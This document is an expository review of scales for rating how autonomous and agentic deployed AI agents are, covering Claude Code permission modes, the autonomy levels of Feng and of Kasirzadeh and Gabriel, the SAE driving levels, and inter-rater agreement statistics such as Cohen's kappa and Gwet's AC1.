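# Expert ratings of how agentic deployed AI systems are, and how far raters agree

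## What an agency rating is and what can go wrong with it

An agency rating is a score for how far an AI system can pursue goals and act on the world without a person steering it. Several research groups now publish such scores for products that people can buy or download. They work mostly from documentation, sometimes from source code, and rarely from running the product. In this literature, "AI agent" loosely means software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment, such as editing files or clicking through a website, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. A deployed system is the version that people use, including the model, its tools, interface, permissions and default settings. A coder is the person or language model that assigns the score by applying a rubric, which is a set of written rules and level descriptions.

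Suppose a coder must rate the autonomy of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, using only the product's help pages. The rubric uses the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on the user's role and runs from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user can only watch. The most relevant help page, Anthropic's *permission modes*, lists the settings that determine what the software may do without approval. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In accept-edits mode, it can change files in the working folder without a prompt. In plan mode, it reads and proposes changes, but normally doesn't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's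 place. Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts.

A coder who pictures Manual mode will rate the product near the bottom of the scale, and one who pictures bypass mode will rate it near the top. Auto mode is harder to rate because the score depends on how autonomy is defined. If autonomy means freedom from human involvement, Auto mode suggests a high score, because no person approves the routine steps. But *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and allows that the control may sometimes come from another AI system. Under that definition, the classifier might count as a check and lower the score, unless the coder decides that a classifier shipped inside the product is not external to it. The people who write the rubric have to settle these questions, because the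 help page cannot.

### The properties that coders score

From here on, autonomy means how far a system acts without a human directing or approving its steps. It is different from power or intelligence, though easy to confuse with them. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day in the background of an application and processes large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has high autonomy even though it can do almost nothing. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision.

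Action scope is the set of actions a system can take on the world through its tools and permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, though the two might reason identically about the market. Their term, efficacy, is broader than action scope because it also includes how consequential the environment is.

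Goal complexity is how far a system can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals and planning over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast the simple goal of turning off a light switch with the complex goal of setting the interest rate for a national economy. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle. AlphaGo, the Go program, has very little generality because its skill does not carry over to any other game.

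Two systems can match on one of these properties and differ on the others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo the same autonomy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model they assessed with tools such as browser control. Both carried out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. The language model scored higher on efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so only those three scores distinguish the general assistant from the board-game program. Adding the four scores together would hide which properties differ, and reporting autonomy alone as agency would make the two systems look equally agentic.

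### What exactly receives the score

A rating needs a unit, and there are at least three options: the model (the underlying trained network), the product, or a particular configuration of the product, such as one with certain approvals switched on.

The model is a poor unit to rate for most purposes because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, the same model can have a hugely different profile depending on the environment it runs in and the tools developers attach to it. For example, a model can delete a file when it has access to a command line, but not when it has no tools.

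Many products do not have a single level, although people usually think of the product as the unit being rated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agents coded from public information, puts Claude Code at L1 to L4 because plan mode resembles a simple chatbot while auto-approval allows many steps in a row. Within a single chat product, it puts ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research" functions at L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own workflow agents, is at L1 to L3 while a person designs the agent and at L5 once a database change can trigger it. HubSpot does not fully control the deployed agent, because the customer chose its triggers and approvals. OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, raises the same difficulty because users can select default permissions, full access or a custom file of their own.

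So the rubric has to include a rule about configurations, and each possible rule has a drawback. Scoring the default setting describes what a new user gets, but defaults change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. A coder who scored the default on 13 August and another who scored it two days later could record different levels for the same model and tools, and both be right. Even on a single day, the default can depend on how someone starts the program. According to Anthropic, in recent versions an interactive terminal session normally opens in auto mode, while a run launched from a script with no mode set opens in Manual.

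Scoring the most capable version that a user can readily set up avoids some of this, and Staufer and colleagues did so for platforms on which customers build agents. A cautious reader can learn from such a score how far the product can go, but little about ordinary use. A product that always runs unattended will get the same top score as one that does so only after the user has searched through a settings file to enable it. Reporting a range is the most honest option, but a range of L1 to L4 covers four of the five levels, so it hardly separates one product from another. On balance, scoring a named configuration, with a date and a version number, seems the most defensible choice, though it multiplies the work.

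Feng and colleagues reach a similar position in their proposal for regulating agents. An outside body would issue a certificate stating the maximum autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. Giving the agent a new tool, or moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again.

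### Where the evidence comes from

Coders have three sources of evidence: documents, code and observed behaviour.

Documents include help pages, product websites, demonstration videos and the system cards in which developers report their safety tests. They take little effort to read and they exist for closed products, which matters because 23 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued are fully closed source. Their weakness is that the developer decides what to publish, so the coder sees the product as the developer describes it.

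A rater can see what the developer built by reading the code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications associated with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, by reading the software that routes messages between the language model, its tools and the user. In AutoGen, one parameter sets whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. A rater can check that parameter directly, unlike a marketing claim. Inspecting code also carries no risk that the agent will do damage during the assessment, and it could scale to many applications.

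Even so, the parameter can mislead. An agent set to ask after every step may carry on after a delay if its developer also gave it an automatic reply. In some designs, one agent talks to the human while running several sub-agents that never do, so a coder who looks for a human in the loop will find one but may still miss most of the activity. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge more generally that code does not show behaviour that emerges only in complex environments, or how an agent adjusts to what its user types.

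Observed behaviour is what the system does when it runs, in a test or in records of real use. Feng and colleagues sketch a test called an assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the agent on a task with no human help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester runs it again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The autonomy level depends on the least user involvement the agent needed to pass. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so the method takes a lot of work, and the result holds only for the tasks and configuration the tester picked.

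### Three ways a rating can fail

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent coders give the same system the same score. Researchers usually report it as kappa or alpha, statistics that correct for the agreement coders would reach if they scored at random but used each score as often as they actually did. Low reliability often comes from ambiguity in the rubric. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after it has tried several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click, and two careful people can answer differently. In their pilot, three researchers agreed least about which actions an application could take, partly because its developers could add their own tools outside the framework.

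The evidence may also be missing or slanted. A coder who finds no mention of an emergency stop does not know whether the product lacks one. Staufer and colleagues therefore record "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they confirmed the absence. A numerical scale has no natural way to record that distinction, so a coder who must enter a number will tend to score missing evidence low or high by habit. Slant is harder to spot, and it can make a product seem more or less agentic. A company has reason to emphasize how much its product does alone on a sales page and the approvals it requires on a security page.

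The remaining failure is a lack of validity, when a score does not measure the property it is named after. Suppose an agent in the assisted evaluation passes easy tasks unaided but needs advice on hard ones. The procedure gives it L5 on the easy tasks and L3 on the hard ones, although its permissions and design have not changed. The score then reflects competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A simpler case is the AI Agent Index's working rule for goal complexity, which requires an agent to reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and accept a task without step-by-step instructions. The rule is a sensible threshold for including an agent in a catalogue but a weak measure of planning, since three web searches in a row require hardly any planning.

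Agreement between coders does not protect against either of the last two failures. Two coders might score four products from their help pages and both write 2, 2, 3 and 4. Records of use, scored on the same rubric, might put the products at 4, 2, 4 and 4, because the first and third help pages describe approval steps that most customers have switched off. If the score is meant to describe the products as people run them, both coders are wrong about the same two products because they read the same pages. A third coder who had seen the records and wrote 4, 2, 4 and 4 would be right about all four, but would lower agreement across all pairs of coders from 100% to 67%.

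Predictive validity is narrower: it is the extent to which a score forecasts behaviour that someone observes later or separately. If products at L4 do not run longer between human interventions than products at L2, the scale lacks predictive validity, even if the coders agree and describe the design accurately. User behaviour is one reason to expect scores to predict poorly. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The company published that figure while arguing for fewer prompts, and the high rate may partly reflect that most of the commands are harmless. Still, a coder who infers close human control from "requires approval" is probably inferring too much.

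Two agents can also be correctly rated at different levels of autonomy but pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money entirely on its own with an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same, and they consider the dangers similar.

### Who wants the ratings

Researchers want agency ratings so they can track a market that developers document unevenly. A few wrong scores do little harm for that purpose, as long as they are not all too high or all too low.

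Individual ratings matter more to regulators. The EU AI Act already refers to degrees of autonomy, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the field has no standard way to measure them. They warn that without gradations, the same rules will apply to very different agents and be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Once legal duties depend on a score, developers also have a reason to write their documentation with the score in mind. Cihon and colleagues list liability as another use, since how responsibility is divided between a user and a developer depends partly on who could have intervened.

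Buyers and companies that run agents need a rating for the configuration they will use, and an average over all customers doesn't help them much. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents organisations build in-house into risk tiers, adopts the L1 to L5 levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels.

People also disagree about whether a given system is a tool or an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and the leading companies' definitions differ. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the language model itself direct the process and the use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model to file expense reports overnight arguably meets the first description but not the second. Lassiter and Bent prefer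 to treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, but anyone deciding which systems count as agents still needs a cutoff. Staufer and colleagues included systems rated L2 or higher in their catalogue, and a cutoff of L4 would have made it shorter.

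## The scales coders use for autonomy, goal complexity and action scope

Numbered scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines by remote control, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels to ranges on that scale. The closest model for rating agents, though, is *J3016* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from those levels.

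### The driving levels

J3016 divides driving into parts and records who does each one. The parts are steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, and taking over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. SAE International calls this last part the fallback. The conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, make up the operational design domain.

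At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, because it can bring the car to safety itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, but it drives only in the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to particular conditions.

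Each boundary depends on a yes-or-no question, so the levels are mutually exclusive. A traffic-jam feature that usually handles its own fallback but sometimes needs the driver is Level 3. SAE International rejects calling it a "partial" Level 4, as well as fractional levels such as 2.5. It also classifies features rather than vehicles, which avoids the problem of products with several modes. One car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant and Level 4 valet parking.

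Other parts of the scheme transfer badly to AI agents. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the level is assigned based on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 3 feature stays at Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over has fallen asleep. This works when the manufacturer assigns the level, because it knows the design, but an outside coder rating an AI agent from a help page has to infer the intent.

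SAE International also says that a level means little without its design domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology than they do. The user's role and the operating conditions are separate axes, and SAE acknowledges that J3016 combines them into one set of levels for simplicity. SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people apply it to anything from Level 1 upwards and partly because in law it means self-governing. Agent researchers still use the word, in several senses.

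### From levels to characteristics of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, used no levels at all. They wanted to anticipate harms from machine-learning systems that people do not fully control, and they named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
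- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

For example, a user doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the results. A more agentic system would take only the topic, then search for and select the papers itself.

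Chan and colleagues deliberately left autonomy off the list because it combines characteristics they wanted to keep separate. They say it corresponds mostly to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but say they lack agency. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first edition of the catalogue, adopted the four characteristics as the source of risks specific to agents.

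*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published the same year, also treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It has four components, which are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. A program that is expert at any board game handles more complex environments than one that plays only chess. A human customer-service representative is more adaptable than a rule-based system because the human can deal with unforeseen requests. The example for independent execution comes from the driving scale, with a car capable of Level 3 driving having more of it than one that a person must operate continuously.

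Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance on a task, but their definitions partly depend on competence. They define independent execution as the extent to which a system can *reliably* achieve its goals with little supervision, and a goal can include a target level of reliability. A coder who marks an agent down because it often fails would be following the definition of independent execution but ignoring the distinction between agenticness and performance.

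Neither paper describes levels, so a coder could use the papers to argue that one system is more agentic than another, but not to score a single system.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales

The levels come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who use "principal" to mean the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. Three of the four properties have a simple scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
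|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take control | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
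| 3 | Does most tasks independently; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that require different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks independently in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some hard in themselves | Most human cognitive domains |
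| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets underspecified objectives | All human cognitive tasks |

Coders use a grid to rate efficacy, the property closest to action scope. They judge how much the agent can change its environment, then whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a simulated environment, somebody can often reset the state. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical one, the agent manipulates tangible objects directly.

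| Environment | No impact (only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If the three active kinds of impact are numbered from 1 to 3, and the three environments likewise, every score in the grid is the sum of the two numbers minus one. A step from simulated to mediated therefore counts as much as a step from constrained to intermediate impact. For example, a robot that can open one valve and an agent with complete control of a game world both get E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these judgments as heuristics and accept that the weighting may need to change for particular uses.

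The environment categories also don't cover the setting where most current products operate. An agent that buys something through a website isn't in a physical environment, because it manipulates no tangible object, or in a mediated one, because no human has to translate its output into an effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools mainly in a mediated environment, but note that it can affect the world more directly by calling other software. A second coder might reasonably move it one row down.

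Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest ways to measure the properties more precisely. For efficacy, one candidate is empowerment, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67. For goal complexity, a coder could compare the number of steps in a plan with the number people need for a similar task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also link the levels of goal complexity to the classes that computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. But they associate both GC.3 and GC.4 with the class NP, which is roughly the problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the link doesn't help a coder choose between those two levels.

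### How the four profiles came about

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the scales to four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

They assigned these scores themselves, as an illustration, and gave a paragraph of reasons for each system. They describe no coding procedure and report no second coder. Each score in the table is therefore one joint opinion, and the table can't show whether other people would read the level descriptions the same way.

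Some of the reasons fit the descriptions well. Waymo gets A.4 because the car makes its own decisions in traffic, but the company can monitor it remotely and the car may ask for human help in rare cases. It gets GC.4 because it has to trade off safety, speed and passenger comfort while planning a route and avoiding obstacles.

The other cases are easier to dispute. AlphaGo gets A.3 because it plays without oversight, although people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. But playing Go is arguably a single automated task, which matches the wording of A.1, and it is also a case of doing everything independently in certain circumstances, which matches A.4. ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3, the level for splitting a goal into subgoals, even though, according to the accompanying text, it lacks the reasoning to do so when the goal is complex enough. These scores may all be defensible,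 but a coder with only the level descriptions could easily choose different ones.

### Feng and colleagues' five levels

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Their levels therefore describe how involved the user is, and the user may be a person or another AI agent. Each level requires the product to have certain controls, which a coder can look for in the interface. The examples in the last column are based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

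| Level and user's role | Who does what | Controls the product must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | User-managed planning; a request or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit or take over the agent's work | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent |
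| L3, consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give feedback richer than a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, which writes reports |
| L4, approver | The agent involves the user only for failures, risky steps or required approvals | Approval for consequential actions; adjustable conditions for asking | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5, observer | The agent plans and does everything; the user reads the log | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research system |

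To show that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent and hold nearly everything about it constant. It has a frontier model that can operate a graphical interface, and tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. It works on a computer it shares with the user, who always asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

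At L1 the user does the research, while the agent suggests search queries, summarizes reports and completes lines of code. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and still does some of the work, such as forming hypotheses and analyzing the data. If a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides whether to skip it.

At L3 the user can comment on the plan and request changes, but may have no way to edit the agent's work or take over. The agent asks, for example, which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. At L4 the agent shows its plan only for transparency. It requests passwords where it needs them, skips other articles it cannot open, and proposes a bulleted report for the user to confirm, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. At L5 the agent turns the original request into a finished report with code and figures,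 and the user can only watch or switch it off.

The example shows that the same model and tools can support all five arrangements, but not that coders could tell them apart, since the five versions are sketches that nobody has built. Product documentation also often omits details like the one-line differences between the sketches, such as whether the agent asks an open question or offers a format to confirm.

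### Three meanings of autonomy

The autonomy scales differ in what their levels describe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels describe the tasks the system performs, and Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role. Morris and colleagues' levels describe the AI's role, which can be a tool, consultant, collaborator or expert.

The last two scales both have "consultant" and "collaborator" levels, but in opposite orders. Morris and others use "consultant" for the AI and place it below "collaborator". Feng and colleagues use it for the user and place it above "collaborator", because a person who only gives advice has handed over more of the work. A coder who remembers the label but not whom it describes will put the two levels in the wrong order.

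Some researchers instead score how much the human is involved. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses the five levels of the Human Agency Scale by Shao and others, which run from an AI that handles the task alone to one that needs continuous human involvement. The middle level is an equal partnership that outperforms either party alone. This definition combines involvement with performance, and a coder reading one conversation cannot check how well the person or the AI would have done separately.

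### One travel agent on both scales

Suppose a company sells an agent that books trips. The user enters a destination, dates and a budget of €900. The agent searches, chooses a flight and a hotel, fills in the forms and stops once, before paying, so the user can accept or reject the booking.

This product is L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user only signs off on a consequential action. It is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because the agent does most of the work but needs input for a critical decision. The difference between 4 and 3 is not meaningful by itself, since Feng and colleagues' scale starts at 1 and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's starts at 0. The important comparison is how each score changes when the company changes the product.

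| Product | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent that stops before every payment | L4 | A.3 |
| The same agent, paying alone up to €300 and asking above that | L4 | A.4 |
| The same agent, stopping before every payment and also asking about hotels and seats | L3 | A.3 |
| Fare watcher that buys one chosen ticket when the price drops, with only a log and an off switch | L5 | A.1 |

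The €300 allowance raises the autonomy score on only one of the scales. It raises the score to A.4, because an A.4 system can do everything independently "in certain circumstances", and a cheap trip is such a circumstance. On Feng and colleagues' scale the agent stays at L4, because the user of an L4 agent may set the conditions for approval in advance.

Asking the user about hotels and seats has the opposite effect, lowering the agent to L3 on Feng and colleagues' scale but leaving it at A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Feng and colleagues separate approval from consultation, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word "input", which covers both a yes-or-no answer and a discussion of hotels.

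The fare watcher is at the top of one scale because the user does nothing but watch, and near the bottom of the other because it performs a single automated task. Two coders could each apply their own rubric correctly and still disagree about which of the company's products is the most autonomous.

Much of this depends on what counts as a "task", which the level descriptions don't define. The full booking agent could also be A.1 if booking a trip is one task, but A.3 fits better if searching, comparing, choosing and paying are separate tasks. Coders have to guess unless the rubric defines the term, which would take one sentence.

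On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity scale, the booking agent is GC.3 if finding a flight and then a hotel is fairly direct, but GC.4 if fitting both into €900 counts as balancing subgoals. Its efficacy score depends on whether the user must press the payment button. If so, the environment looks mediated, because a human decides whether the purchase goes through. If not, the environment falls between mediated and physical, and a coder may well raise the score. Changing this one approval setting can therefore raise the scores for both autonomy and efficacy, even though the agent has the same tools. Feng and colleagues avoid this double counting because they treat access to tools as part of agency, which their levels do not score. A coder using their levels therefore needs a second rubric to record goal complexity or action scope.

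### Order, spacing and overlap

Feng and colleagues' levels are clearly ordered by the kind of contact the user has with the agent, but not by the amount. An L4 agent that requests fifty approvals in an hour takes up far more of the user's attention than an L3 agent that asks one question about preferences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels are harder to order because something different changes at each step. From A.1 to A.2 it is mainly the number of tasks, from A.2 to A.3 how closely the principal must stay involved, and from A.3 to A.4 the circumstances. AlphaGo, a narrow system, is high on the last of these and low on the first.

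There is no reason to think the levels on any of these scales are evenly spaced. In a car, Level 2 automates a second control while the driver keeps watching the road, whereas Level 3 lets the driver stop watching. Among agents, the step from L4 to L5 removes every way to change the agent's course except turning it off, which seems a much larger change than the step from L3 to L4. This makes an average level hard to interpret, and for a product that ranges from L1 to L4, the midpoint of 2.5 doesn't match any of its modes.

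The levels also overlap in places and leave gaps in others. According to Feng and colleagues, agents at lower levels also request approvals, and an L4 agent contacts the user only to resolve blockers. Under a strict reading, an L4 booking agent becomes an L3 agent if it asks a single question about a window seat. SAE International is similarly strict about cars, keeping a feature at Level 3 if it relies on the driver even sometimes. This rule seems too harsh for an agent that asks such a question once in a hundred trips, but any softer rule needs a threshold that Feng and colleagues do not give.

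The scale leaves a gap between L4 and L5. For example, the booking agent might never ask the user for anything, yet leave a chat box open so the user can change the trip while it works. This agent is not clearly L4, because it requests no approvals, and it is not L5, because at L5 the user can only switch the agent off. Autonomy is defined by whether the agent needs the user, but the description of L5 adds whether the user can intervene. Coders need to answer these two questions separately, because an agent that never asks but accepts corrections is safer than one that ignores them.

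### The case for levels, and what one number loses

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for levels mainly so that oversight can match each property of a system. A system at A.1 might need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. An evaluator can check an agent with a simple goal by comparing its output with the instructions, but this is much harder when the goal involves long-term planning or trade-offs. A system's generality affects whether the rules for a single sector are enough.

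Feng and colleagues add that levels help developers decide what to test. They would examine long-term planning more rigorously in L4 and L5 agents, and would look at how L2 and L3 agents decide when to consult the user. Levels could also help people combine agents, since a group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions. A higher level is not necessarily better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system has limited capabilities, contained effects and robust alignment.

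These arguments support separate scores much more than a combined one. Adding up the four profiles gives AlphaGo 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 and Waymo 14. Waymo comes first only because all four properties count equally. If generality counts double, Waymo and Claude tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. In only three of the six possible pairs of systems, one system scores at least as high as the other on every property, so the weights cannot change their order. In the other three pairs, the order can depend on how much the coder values each property.

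A single autonomy level can also conflate what an agent is able to do with what its operator lets it do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) scores technical capability on a five-level scale and sets the allowed autonomy separately, so that the capability score informs the decision without determining it. Feng and colleagues make much the same distinction when they call autonomy a design decision, but a reader who sees only "L2" cannot tell whether the agent is weak or restrained. The three-level rubric that Cihon and colleagues use for code leaves fewer boundaries to disagree about, but it has the same limitation.

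*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) pairs five autonomy levels, adapted from Feng and colleagues, with five levels of agency that describe the agent's operational reach. Whether somebody can undo an action belongs to the agency scale, because it depends on the tool and the cost of reversing the action, and approval does not change it. For example, the booking agent at L4 needs the same click from the user to book a refundable hotel room or a non-refundable flight, but the user can cancel only the room without losing the money.

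## How agreement between coders is measured

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two coders give the same answer. If two coders read the help pages of 20 products to decide whether each has high autonomy, and they give the same answer for 16, their raw agreement is 16/20, or 80%.

That figure can flatter the coders. Two people who each wrote "high" for nine products in ten, at random and without opening a help page, would still match on about 82% of them. Researchers therefore usually add a chance-corrected coefficient, which in most cases has the form

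(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that nobody observes Pₑ. It comes from an assumption about how coders would answer if they had nothing real to agree on, and the coefficients differ mainly in that assumption.

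### Two coders and the prevalence problem

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, suits exactly two coders and unordered categories. For each category, the share of items that one coder put in it is multiplied by the share that the other coder put in it, and Pₑ is the sum of these products.

Suppose the coders agree on 16 of 20 products, rating 9 as "high" autonomy and 7 as not high, and each coder rates 2 other products "high" that the other does not. Each coder then rates 11 of the 20 products "high", so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60.

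If the coders instead agree on "high" for 15 products and on the other rating for 1, each coder says "high" for 17 of the 20. Pₑ rises to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22. The coders agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is almost two thirds lower in the second because one answer is much more common.

Real studies show the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.41. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used two annotators to check a system for tracking AI harms, kappa was exactly 0 on some tasks because one annotator gave the same answer every time. When an annotator does that, Pₒ and Pₑ both equal the share of items for which the other annotator chose that answer, so kappa has to be 0.

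Several statisticians have proposed coefficients that depend less on prevalence. The simplest, PABAK, fixes Pₑ at 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, which makes the coefficient 2Pₒ − 1. Kilem Gwet's AC1 sets Pₑ at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all answers that are "high", so Pₑ shrinks as the split between answers becomes more uneven. The table applies all three coefficients to the 20 products, with two disagreements in each direction in every case.

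| Agreed "high" / agreed "not high" | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 7 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 15 / 1 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 16 / 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Kappa's low values in cases like the last two contain real information, although Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, consider them misleading and argue for AC1 instead. In the 15/1 case, five products were rated as lacking high autonomy by at least one coder, but only one of the five was rated that way by both. That should worry someone who wants to find the less autonomous products, and neither raw agreement nor AC1 shows it.

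AC1 can also be high when coders agree only by chance. Menzner and Leidner note that it can be positive even if the coders answer independently from the same lopsided distribution. For example, two coders who each say "high" at random 85% of the time will match on 74.5% of products on average, which gives an AC1 of about 0.66 and a kappa of 0. Menzner and Leidner also cite Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 measures something different from kappa, so replacing kappa with it does not fix kappa's problems.

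This matters for action scope if coders record it as a checklist. Suppose the list has 30 possible actions and each coder ticks three, with none in common. They still agree about the 24 actions that neither ticked, so raw agreement is 80% and AC1 is 0.76. Adding irrelevant actions to the list would raise both figures.

No coefficient can make up for a sample with too little variety. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) proves that, under its model of coding, the ratings alone cannot establish the coders' reliability if all the items might belong to one category. A catalogue that admits only fairly agentic products has a mild version of this problem because it leaves out plain chatbots, which raters would easily tell apart from the rest. It is sensible to choose a main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report it with raw agreement and the number of items in each category.

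### Why ordered levels need weights

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On Feng and colleagues' scale, two coders who choose L4 and L5 disagree about whether the user approves anything, and kappa counts this the same as the much larger disagreement between L1 and L5.

Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. It is still for two coders only. One way to write it is

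weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

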